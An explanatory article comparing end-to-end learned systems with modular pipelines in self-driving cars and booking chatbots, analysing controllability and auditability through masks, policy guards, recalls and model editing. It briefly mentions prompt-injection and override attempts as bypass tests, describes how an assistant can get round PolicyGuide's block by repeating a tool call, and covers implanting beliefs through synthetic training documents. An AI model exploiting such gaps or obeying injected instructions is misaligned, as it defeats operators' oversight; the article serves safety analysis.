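# End-to-end learned systems versus modular pipelines: the safety tradeoffs

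## What end-to-end, modular and hybrid mean

Engineers have two basic ways to build software that turns raw input into an action, as in a self-driving car or a chatbot that books train tickets. In a modular pipeline, they divide the job among modules that each have their own task and a defined input and output, and run them in a set order. The information one module passes to the next, such as a list of detected vehicles or a filled-in booking form, is called the interface. In an end-to-end system, they train one network from raw input to final output, and no intermediate result limits what information later stages can use. A hybrid system keeps a large end-to-end core and adds readable intermediate outputs, explicit rules or a separate checker.

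The difference matters for safety because a person can inspect and test intermediate results at the interfaces between modules, and sometimes stop them there. Fusing the modules may remove those interfaces, depending on details that the terms "end-to-end", "modular" and "hybrid" don't specify.

### One booking and one cyclist

Suppose a traveler types "Two tickets to York on Friday morning, nothing over £40" into a booking chatbot built as a pipeline. An understanding module turns the sentence into an intent (book) and slots with values (destination York, day Friday, tickets two, maximum price 40). A state tracker merges these with anything the traveler typed earlier, such as a departure from Leeds, into one record called the belief state. The retrieval step queries the timetable with that record and returns one matching train. A policy module selects the next move, "offer the 08:15", and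 a generation module words it as "There is an 08:15 at £31 each. Shall I book two seats?" The tracker and the policy together make up the dialogue manager. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) describes the same chain using a restaurant bot. In a strict pipeline like this, the generation module receives only the chosen move, not the traveler's own words.

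When a cyclist swings out from behind a parked van, a driverless car's perception module turns camera and laser data into a list of objects, including the cyclist, with their positions and speeds. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds ahead. Planning computes a trajectory that slows the car and leaves room for the cyclist, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as the classical arrangement, with sensing and map localization before perception. Real pipelines have many more parts. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) counts around thirty modules in six layers in Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

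Fusing the chatbot's modules leaves one language model that reads the whole conversation and writes the reply word by word, and it doesn't need a booking form. Fusing the car's modules leaves one network that takes in pixels and produces a command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of this kind, built at NVIDIA for steering alone. It has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters, takes in one camera image and outputs one number, the inverse of the turning radius. Its designers intended the earlier layers to extract features and the last few to act as the controller, but they note that end-to-end training allows no clean break between the two jobs. If engineers extended such a network to handle cyclists, it would represent a cyclist only as a pattern of activity across its layers, with no list of objects to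 check.

### Four questions in place of two labels

Researchers use the term "end-to-end" for different things. Zhang calls the four-part chatbot "modular end-to-end" because every part is a neural network. In *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016), Wen, Vandyke and colleagues use "end-to-end trainable" to mean that every module except the database lookup can learn from data. They trained the belief trackers first and froze them before training everything else, so no error signal from the final reply reached the trackers.

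In driving, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reserves "modular end-to-end" for designs that keep perception, prediction and planning distinct but optimize them under one shared objective. Such designs have to be differentiable, meaning that the training error can flow backward through every part. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the name to a whole family of in-between designs. A regulator who hears that a system is "end-to-end" has therefore learned rather little. Four questions are more informative:

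1. Did the developers train the parts together?
2. Is there an intermediate output that a person can read?
3. Does the next stage receive only that output, or hidden vectors as well? (Hidden vectors are the long lists of numbers inside a network, to which nobody has assigned a meaning.)
4. Can anything outside the network veto the result?

Knowing that a module produces a readable output doesn't settle what the next stage receives. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an open design choice. An upstream module can pass on compact final outputs such as bounding boxes, high-dimensional internal features, or both. The paper reports that existing driving networks differ: the planner in UniAD and VAD uses hidden features from the perception modules, while the planner in OccNet uses their final outputs.

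If the planner receives only the object list, anyone who reads the list sees all the information the planner had. If the planner also receives hidden vectors, the list can be accurate and still have little to do with why the car braked. A faithful intermediate output is a readable intermediate result on which the final output causally depends. Researchers can test whether an intermediate output is faithful by changing it and observing how the car's action changes.

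The possibility of a veto is separate from the other three. A runtime safety filter checks each proposed action before execution and blocks or alters unsafe ones. Engineers can add one to even a very opaque network, or leave it out of a standard modular pipeline.

| System | Trained together? | Readable intermediate output? | What the next stage receives | Where an outside veto fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
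| Textbook pipeline | No | Yes | The readable output only | Any interface |
| Pixels-to-steering network | Yes | No | Hidden vectors | The final command |
| Language model with tools | The model, not the tools | Yes, the tool call | The tool gets only the call; the model gets everything | The tool call |
| PARA-Drive | Yes | Yes, on side branches | Hidden vectors | The final plan |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | Hidden vectors, plus a readable map in a last correction | The final plan |
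| One language model, several prompts | Same weights throughout | Yes, text | Whatever text the developer passes on | Any interface |

### The hard cases

A single language model can handle the booking job and query the timetable by producing a structured call with York, Friday and the price limit as arguments. An outside program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. This arrangement predates today's assistants. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2017) presents a network that tracks the state of the conversation, issues such calls to a knowledge base and uses the results in its replies.

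A tool call lets a program check the model's action before carrying it out, but it doesn't restrict the model's reply. The timetable receives only the call, so the call is an exact record of what the search was for, and the program that executes it can refuse, for instance when a purchase exceeds £40. The model generates its reply from the search result, the entire conversation and everything it learned in training, so it can quote a fare that the timetable never returned. Retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents from an external store and gives them to a language model to answer from, has the same limitation. Anyone can read the documents, but the answer can include claims that aren't in them.

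A driving system may draw a box around a cyclist on its dashboard without using that box as an interface to the planner. In PARA-Drive, by Weng and colleagues, the object, map and motion displays are parallel branches off the same internal bird's-eye-view features that feed the planner. The modules train together but don't depend on one another, and an operator can switch the displays off on the road to gain speed. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) chose this design for their experiments in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* partly because its planner operates independently of the display tasks. Neither a correct box nor a missing one therefore proves whether the planned path allows for the cyclist.

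The branches do help in training. Weng and colleagues found that leaving out the mapping branch could produce plans that ran off the lane or the road, even when the usual error and collision scores barely changed. Because the displays and the plan share features, a display also gives some evidence of what those features contain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reasonably describes such outputs as offering clues to a model's understanding of a scene but little insight into its exact inner workings.

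UniAD is harder to classify. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from four perception and prediction modules and a planner. They trained the perception parts for six passes through the data, then the whole system together for twenty. Every module produces a readable output: tracked objects, a road map, forecast paths, and a grid of the cells that other road users will occupy. But the modules mostly pass each other hidden "query" vectors. The planner combines a vector that represents the car itself with a command such as "turn left", and uses the bird's-eye-view features directly.

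Hu and colleagues report, as a strength of the design, cases where the tracker missed an object but the planned path was still reasonable. This is good for passengers but less reassuring for an investigator, because it shows that the plan does not depend on the object list.

One readable output in UniAD does have a direct grip on the car. After the network proposes a trajectory τ̂, an optimizer looks for a nearby trajectory τ that minimizes

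f(τ) = λ_coord ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_obs Σ_t D(τ_t, Ô_t),

where Ô_t is the predicted occupancy grid at time t and D grows as the path nears an occupied cell. The two weights λ set how strongly the optimizer holds to the original plan and how strongly it avoids obstacles. This step runs only when the system drives, not in training. In the team's ablation it cut the collision rate at one second from 0.30% to 0.13% and at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, while the plans drifted slightly further from what the human driver had done.

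Erasing the cyclist from the grid removes the push away from him, so the grid is a faithful intermediate output for this last correction, though not for the plan as a whole. The grid and the plan come from the same network and the same camera features, so the correction is not an outside veto. A cyclist missing from those features would be missing from both. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for the same reason and redundancy provides no protection.

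Engineers can measure how much a planner depends on each upstream module by removing modules. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) draws on the PARA-Drive study to argue that planning is more sensitive to some modules than others, so selective removal can save computation while preserving driving performance. The paper focuses on efficiency, but an auditor could run the same experiment to learn which readable outputs matter to planning.

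A system built from several prompted copies of one language model is nearly the reverse of UniAD, which has separate modules with opaque connections. Zhang's SGP-TOD system uses a single frozen model with two prompts. The first prompt elicits the belief state, which the program looks up in the database. The second takes the belief state and the database result and elicits the next action and the reply. Everything that passes between the stages is text, which a developer can log, edit or block. The developer also decides whether a stage sees only that text, since pasting the full conversation into every prompt removes the restriction. But the stages are not independent, because they share one set of weights. If the model misreads "Friday week" in one role, a second copy instructed to check the booking may well misread it too.

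### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

End-to-end driving is older than most of the pipelines it now competes with. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University with a network that had a single hidden layer of 29 units. The network took in a 30-by-32 video image, an 8-by-32 laser range image and one unit for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings, and 45 of its outputs represented directions from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove 400 meters of wooded path at half a meter per second. The university's conventional vision software drove about as accurately at twice that speed. Training the network took half an hour, while the conventional system took many months to develop.

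The difficulty of interpreting end-to-end systems was apparent from the start. When ALVINN was trained on roads of one width, its hidden units acted as filters for whole roads; when the widths varied, a typical unit detected a single road edge. No programmer had chosen either scheme, so Pomerleau had to work them out afterwards from diagrams of the weights. To test whether the laser mattered, he gave the network a range image with no obstacles and found no noticeable loss in its driving.

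Conversational systems remained modular for longer. By the mid-2010s researchers were using reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the policy module, but the understanding and generation modules still needed labeled examples. Wen and colleagues' system of April 2016 kept a readable belief state but also gave the policy a hidden vector computed directly from the user's sentence, so it could handle ambiguous requests. The training data came from about 680 crowdsourced conversations about Cambridge restaurants and cost around $400.

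The NVIDIA steering network appeared in the same month. It learned from at most about 72 hours of human driving, and on a typical New Jersey trip it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The case for fusion is still essentially the one Bojarski and colleagues made for dropping the intermediate steps: people choose targets such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving.

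Both fields have since moved toward end-to-end networks and also toward more explicit structure. Pre-trained language models let developers put all four dialogue tasks into one network, but Zhang describes such systems as still producing a belief state, querying the database, and then generating the reply from the conversation, the belief state and the database result. From about 2020, retrieval-augmented generation extended the lookup from tables to free text. In driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a move from predicting steering directly to producing structured plans, with UniAD as the turning point. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the industry's shift to end-to-end networks to 2024 and 2025.

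Robotics researchers developed the vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot or vehicle movements. RT-2, a milestone in the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the basic method. It adds action tokens to the output vocabulary of a model that could already answer questions about pictures. Usually, engineers divide the range of each continuous control, such as a joint angle, into bins, and the model predicts a bin as it would a word. Many newer designs add a separate output stage that generates a smooth stretch of motion all at once.

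Xu and colleagues divide these systems into perception, "brain" and action modules, but in most of them the modules pass hidden vectors to each other, so those systems count as single networks under the four questions. In some hierarchical versions, which are closer to hybrids, a language-capable model picks a discrete skill and a lower-level controller carries it out.

### The properties at stake

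Critics of fused designs mostly talk about "interpretability", which runs several complaints together. The 2020 driving survey credits defined interfaces and fixed rules with making a pipeline's behavior predictable within its established capabilities. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that without intermediate outputs it is hard to clarify the rationale for a decision or to identify where an error began, and Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, goes further and denies that users of an end-to-end system can trace the cause of a bad decision at all. Pulled apart, the complaints concern three properties:

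- Controllability is the ability to make a specified change in behavior take effect, without side effects and without its being bypassed.
- Auditability is the ability of an outsider to establish from records what an output relied on and whether it met the requirements.
- Failure localization is identifying the part or step whose correction would have prevented a failure.

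## Controllability: changing or forbidding one behavior

Suppose the company behind the train-booking chatbot adds a rule that the bot must never confirm a booking before reading out the price. Controlling this behavior means passing three tests. The effect test requires that premature confirmations stop. The side-effect test requires that everything else stay the same, so the bot shouldn't start reciting fares to someone who only wants a platform number, or refuse bookings it used to complete. The bypass test requires that the bot still follow the rule when a traveler types "skip the details and just book it", when a web page it reads contains hidden hostile instructions, and when it receives odd inputs that nobody tried beforehand.

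Controllability is different from instruction-following, which is how often a model follows the instructions in its input, usually averaged over ordinary requests. A model can follow instructions very well and still fail the bypass test, because "just book it" is also an instruction. The average is also the wrong statistic for a prohibition, because what matters is whether the model violates it in rare conversations.

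Driving engineers have a similar criterion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, require that developers fix any reproducible mistake immediately, without compromising the system's overall performance. This covers both the effect and the side effects of a fix, and adds speed. They call end-to-end approaches "an engineering nightmare" by this standard, though their evidence comes from a chatbot, GPT-4, which they say got worse during attempts to keep improving it. They work for Mobileye, which sells the engineered alternative.

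### Which outputs an operator can reach

Control theory offers a formal version of the effect test. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation with a model as a system that an operator steers through inputs. The conversation starts from an opening text x₀. The operator supplies prompts u₀, u₁ and so on from some permitted set U, the model produces an output x_t at each turn, and a readout h turns that output into a measured value y_t = h(x_t), such as its length or its formality. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of prompts can produce from that opening:

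R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some u₀, …, u_{t−1} in U give y_t = y }.

A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. Since nobody can try every opening, Cheng and colleagues relax this to the α-controllable set, which contains the values the model can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings. For example, with four openings and a request for a sentence of one to ten words, the controllable set at α = 0.25 is the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 if the model can reach each of them from three of the openings and every other length from fewer.

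The method needs no access to the model's internals. It samples prompts, records the outputs, and repeats this from many openings. If the possible values fall into N bins, then

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples are enough to catch, with probability at least 1 − δ, every bin that turns up with probability p or more.

In one experiment, three small models, of three to four billion parameters, wrote stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1. A separate classifier scored each story, and the next prompt included the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overshot the target after a correction, even though the correction included the exact numbers. Coverage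 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random answers. So a model that can produce the full range of formality may still not produce the level requested.

These models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee for one task and one distribution of prompts doesn't transfer to another. The method also deliberately ignores outputs rarer than p, but a ban succeeds when the forbidden output lies outside the reachable set. With two bins, allowed and forbidden, 368 samples give 95% confidence of having seen anything that happens at least 1% of the time. For something that happens once in a million conversations, the same formula requires about 3.7 million samples. The formula also assumes sampled prompts, whereas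 a determined user searches for one that produces the forbidden output.

### One rule in three dialogue managers

In a hand-written dialogue manager, the price rule is a condition on one action. The belief state gets an extra field, price_read, which starts as false. The program sets it to true when it outputs the sentence containing the fare, and resets it if the traveler changes the train. Whenever the policy selects "confirm", the program checks the field and reads out the price instead if the field is false. The rule takes effect at once, and a developer can list the situations it affects, because it changes the bot's behavior only when the bot would have confirmed too early. The traveler cannot override the rule, because nothing the traveler types can set the field. But the rule depends on the field being correct. If the program fails to reset it after a change of train, the bot will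 confirm a £58 ticket after reading out only the earlier fare of £31.

A learned manager can keep the same guarantee. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, trained a recurrent network to choose among a fixed list of action templates, and let the developer's code supply a mask, a string of ones and zeros marking which actions are permitted at that moment. If the network gives action i the probability p_i and the mask has m_i, the final probability is

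m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j.

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "confirm", 0.2 to "read price" and 0.1 to "ask for date", masking "confirm" changes them to 0, 0.67 and 0.33. The mask would prevent a premature confirmation even if the network had learned from thousands of them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a banking system that must not retrieve account information until the user has logged in.

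The guarantee comes from the arithmetic rather than from the paper's experiments, which mainly measured how much training data the developer's code could save. On a restaurant task drawn from real conversations, adding the mask to the best version of the network lowered its share of correct turns from 55.6% to 52.7%. It is hard to attribute that drop to the mask, because the training and test conversations followed deliberately different policies. On logs from Microsoft's own customer support, the network outperformed the existing hand-written manager after about 30 training conversations. That trial used no mask because any question could sensibly follow any other.

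If a single prompted language model replaces the manager, the rule becomes an instruction in the prompt. The instruction makes the model less likely to confirm a booking before stating the price, but no step in the computation sets that probability to zero. Developers can restore part of the mask by withholding the booking tool until the price has appeared in the conversation. This blocks the purchase, but the model can still reply, "You're all booked!" The system also needs a way to determine whether the price has appeared. A program that uses templates can record when it prints the fare, but if the model writes free text, another piece of software has to interpret the conversation.

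### How well assistants keep written policies

*PolicyGuard* (2026) observes that companies put multi-page policies into an assistant's prompt and that this alone is not enough. Measurements from later in 2026 support this.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and scored the result and the procedure separately. In one task, a customer reports a bank error by phone. If the bank wants written confirmation, US rules require it to tell the customer and give the address, so an assistant can file the dispute correctly and still break the rules by omitting that notice. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result and 13.8% did so while following the procedure, which means about four in five of the runs with the right result broke at least one rule.

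The grading was strict, since a single failed finding of any severity failed the run, but it doesn't seem to have been very unfair. An expert who also reviewed 120 runs agreed with about 95% of the automatic judge's procedural failures, although the team had used those same runs to refine the judge. The best model, GLM-5.1, passed both checks 21.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 passed both 20.8% of the time. The team used the newer GPT-6 Astra only as an alternative judge, so the figures don't cover the strongest assistants of late 2026.

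CXBench also includes a modern mechanism similar to the mask. By default, the assistant can only draft an action, and surrounding software submits it after the customer has confirmed matching details. When GPT-5.4 could submit directly, its score on both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, mostly because of checks on the submission mechanism itself. With those checks excluded, the score was 18.3%, and chance could explain the remaining difference. The gate guarantees the order of drafting, confirming and submitting. It had no measurable effect on compliance with other rules, such as giving required notices, and there was no reason to expect one, since each rule a company wants guaranteed needs its own gate.

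An outside checker can cover more of the procedure. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns each company policy into a graph of steps. At every customer message, a second model call identifies which step is still unmet and gives the assistant its next instruction. In tests with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom service tasks, the share of tasks the assistant completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across the three domains.

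A more informative comparison removes the outside checker and puts the same graph in the assistant's own prompt, so the acting model has to keep track of the rules itself. On a 40-task telecom set, reliability was 25.0% with no graph, 32.5% with the graph in the prompt and 67.5% with the checker. On retail, putting the graph in the prompt lowered reliability from 57.5% to 35.0%, while having the checker track the same rules in a separate process raised it to 72.5%.

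Kang and colleagues also report results that separate effect from side effects. Some airline tasks require the assistant to refuse a forbidden change, and others require it to carry out a permitted one. On single attempts with GPT-5.4:

| Guard around the airline assistant | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Permitted changes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (fixed code for each tool) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
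| PolicyGuard (a model checks each proposed change) | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (a model tracks the whole workflow) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

ToolGuard's fixed code caught most of the remaining violations but also halved the useful work. The exact figures are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks, but they suggest that a rule in code can have side effects. PolicyGuard avoided this loss by reading the full conversation and naming the missing step when it blocked a change.

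An assistant can bypass PolicyGuide's block. The software removes the first unauthorized change after each customer message but doesn't intervene again until the next message, so an assistant can ignore the correction and make the change by immediately repeating the call. A developer could close that gap by keeping the block in place, but a language model reading the conversation would still judge which changes are unauthorized, and it would still make mistakes.

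### Steering the course of a conversation

Some requirements apply to a whole conversation. For example, a hospital chatbot that follows up with cancer patients must ask every question on a form once and follow the form's branches. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. In the end-to-end version, one model (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-Chat or GPT-4.1) received the form, the conversation so far and instructions, and managed everything itself. In the modular version, Qwen-Plus worded the questions and extracted the answers, while a program chose what to ask next. The program asked again if an answer was missing, added questions about quitting if the patient had quit smoking, and otherwise moved on to the next group of questions.

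The forms had 10 questions, 45 questions, and 53 questions with branching. Qwen-Plus also simulated the three patients, one concise, one rambling and one vague. All three end-to-end bots handled the short form. On the 45-question form, the three bots had 64 cases of repeated questioning in total, and GPT-4.1 never finished within 80 turns. On the branching form, there were 28 premature endings, 25 cases of skipped questions and 23 wrong jumps. One session ran to 3,133 turns and nearly 200 million tokens.

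The modular bot needed 46.73% fewer turns on average, but this is weak evidence about control because the program also merged related questions into one. Better evidence is that the modular bot still recorded answers accurately on the long forms, while the end-to-end version became less accurate. Liu and colleagues give no matching count of the modular bot's errors, however. The study is good evidence for letting a program keep track of the place in a long form, but the patients were simulated and the models date from 2025, so it doesn't establish how large the advantage would be with real patients or current models.

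Both the checker and the form program sit outside the model. Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-IM*, looked for something like a dialogue manager inside it. They worked with three speech models and five conversational moves: acknowledge, check, explain, query and reply. A small controller reads the model's internal activations and predicts the next move. The system then pushes the model toward that move by adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while it generates:

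h ← h + α c v.

Here v is a direction associated with the move, c is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike methods that edit a fact stored in them.

With no control, the models made the same move as the human in the original recording 34.4% of the time. Predicting a move and writing it into the prompt lowered this to 27.6%. Steering the activations raised it to 46.9%, about the same as fine-tuning the models on human replies (46.6%).

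The low prompt score is partly due to bad predictions. Prompting relied on a language model to pick the move, and the two language models that Avsian and colleagues tested as selectors averaged 39% and 42% accuracy, compared with 60% for the activation controller. In a fairer comparison, where every method was given the correct move, steering scored 60.0% and the best alternative, which generates several candidate replies and picks one, scored 49.6%. The scores also measure agreement with one person's choice, and people respond differently. After the same "do you see what I mean", one listener said yes and another asked a question.

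By the three tests, steering influences behavior strongly but doesn't guarantee it. In one model, steering toward queries raised their share from 5% to 96%, but steering toward replies mostly failed, so the system leaves those turns unsteered. As a side effect, adding a second vector to shorten responses cut the success rate for "explain" from 76% to 28%. The method doesn't reduce the probability of an unwanted move to zero, so it can't enforce the price rule as a mask does.

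### Two driving fixes

Tesla's driver-assistance software was designed to roll slowly through some stop signs until the company turned the feature off in software in a 2022 recall. The problem returned when Tesla moved to a network that learns from human driving, because many people don't stop fully either. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024), citing Elon Musk, reports that Tesla had to remove rolling stops from the training data so that the network wouldn't copy them.

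Making the car stop fully thus went from setting a switch to finding and deleting examples of rolling stops. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the hand-written code has moved into data preparation, where bugs may be harder to detect. They are competitors of Tesla and give no figures for how the retrained cars behaved at stop signs, so their account explains the method but doesn't show how well it works. Filtering the data also controls the behavior only indirectly. A filter that misses some rolling stops leaves some of the habit in place, and one that removes too many ordinary slow approaches could change how the car drives near junctions.

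Waymo's robotaxis are a much better documented case. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,067 vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had long included a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the old feature made it drive on.

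When Waymo changed prediction, a yielding feature that it had not modified began to malfunction. This side-effect failure happened in a system with distinguishable parts, so a defined boundary between two functions doesn't stop a change to one from altering the behavior of the other.

Waymo made the repair quickly, noticing the first known event on September 22, 2025, identifying the mechanism in October, and updating every affected car between November 5 and 17 so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company called its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools there. The Austin school district disagreed that the fixes were sufficient.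 In a letter described by The Robot Report, it counted five incidents that occurred after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem.

Another incident occurred on the morning of January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport-accident investigator, reports that the car sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The new priority rule applies to a school bus with active signals, but the assistant had told the software that there wasn't one. As with the price_read problem, a rule in code depends on the accuracy of the information that triggers it.

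In November 2026, the regulator opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA (2026) states that most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation occurred after the fix was complete, and that it will look for their causes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may therefore have succeeded where the November 2025 update fell short, although incidents can occur without citations.

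The result of the effect test depends on whether it is applied to the software or to the cars' behavior on the road. Waymo could identify the conflicting features and reorder them within weeks, which nobody can do directly in a network that maps pixels to steering. But after the change reached every car, cars kept passing school buses for at least two more months.

### Cases nobody foresaw

An objection to relying on rules is that they only control the cases someone thought of, and Waymo's 2026 recalls support it. An NHTSA (2026) recall notice covers cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and another covers cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep going at speed. On November 30, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because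 of problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The objection is right about prevention, but much of controllability concerns what an operator can do once a problem is known. Waymo had no finished fix for either problem when the flooding and construction notices went out, so in the meantime it tightened the weather limits on its service and restricted freeway driving. An operator can set limits like these even if the software can't recognize a flood, as long as someone knows roughly where the danger lies and accepts losing some service. They work just as well for an end-to-end network.

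Rules can also be made to fail safely by listing permitted actions instead of forbidden ones, so that any action the author didn't imagine is blocked rather than allowed. Hybrid Code Networks worked this way, since the network could only pick from the developer's templates. This suits a booking bot, which has few actions, but it is much less useful for a car in traffic, because no action, including stopping, is safe everywhere.

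Learning from data also requires foresight. Someone had to notice that human drivers roll through stop signs before anyone could filter out the examples. But a learned system can respond, often sensibly, to situations that no rule mentions, and company policies leave many of these. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests assistants on retail returns where the written policy is ambiguous, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that such ambiguity can be mistaken for an error by the assistant. In these cases a strict rule has nothing definite to enforce, so a company that wants a particular outcome has to decide what it is first, whichever architecture it uses.

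## Auditability: a record of what the output relied on

Suppose a traveler complains that the booking chatbot told her she could change her ticket for £10, and the railway then charged her £15. An ombudsman wants to know where the £10 came from. The bot is auditable if he can establish from records what the answer relied on and whether it met the requirements, without taking the company's word for it.

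Auditability is different from interpretability, which means understanding how the numbers inside a network turn its input into its output. If the ombudsman has the fare page that the bot retrieved, and evidence that the reply depended on it, he can settle the complaint without knowing anything about the network's layers. Auditability is also different from an explanation, which a person or program gives after the decision. If the ombudsman asks the bot why it quoted £10, it will generate a plausible answer, but that answer is a new output and may have no connection to the computation that produced the £10.

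Auditability requires a record that is faithful, meaning that the output depended on what the record contains. To create the record, software has to store what the system receives and what passes between its parts while the system runs. This is mostly ordinary engineering, although a system with fewer interfaces has less to store. For example, a speech assistant that turns audio directly into audio leaves no transcript. Faithfulness is harder to establish, because an unfaithful record looks just like a faithful one.

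### Facts in a document store and facts in the weights

The bot can get the £10 fee from a fare page in a document store, using retrieval-augmented generation, or from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted.

If the fee came from the store, the log can show which page it came from, the page's version and the time of retrieval. The company can correct the fee by replacing the page, and it can delete the page with one command. The company can't trace a fee that came from the weights to a page, because training blended the influence of many documents. To correct or delete that fee, it has to change the network itself.

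Researchers have tried to do this precisely with editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT. To find where the network stores a fact, they run the model, swap the activity at one layer for activity from a different input, and measure how much the answer changes. They then rewrite weights in the layers where the swap changed the answer most.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the tests behind model editing's published success rates, which were around 96%, were far too easy. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the model to give the right answers, and asked again under normal conditions. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average with Llama-2-7b-chat, and results were similar with two other models. The older tests had fed the model the correct words of the answer as it generated, and had cut off its output at the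 length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model produced the target answer, "April 1st", but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", which the older tests would have cut off.

Single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated knowledge, but a railway that changes its fares every week would reach 1,000 edits fairly soon. After that many edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%, and the damage to unrelated knowledge was severe. The most successful method, a form of fine-tuning, still got 40.5% of the edits right, but it scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on preserving unrelated knowledge, depending on the model. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an add-on module, preserved unrelated knowledge perfectly but got only about 2% of the edits right.

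Some of the damage is hard to foresee, because an edit to a political fact can change a model's answer about music. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which facts an edit will disturb. They recorded the model's internal activity for each fact at one middle layer and measured how similar each pair of patterns was. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and the size of the disturbance was about 0.70 to 0.92. A developer could use these similarity scores to choose which facts to recheck after an edit, but the scores don't guarantee that the other facts are unaffected.

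More recent comparisons still favor retrieval. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed all the weight-editing methods, most of which collapsed under sequential edits. These experiments used fairly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

A more successful way to put a new fact into the weights is to fine-tune the model on large numbers of generated documents consistent with that fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) found that models trained this way often treated the fact much like genuine knowledge, using it in related questions and keeping to it when challenged, whereas targeted weight edits didn't achieve this. Facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle. Even a successful edit of this kind only solves the problem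 of correction, because the ombudsman still has no record that connects a particular answer to a particular document.

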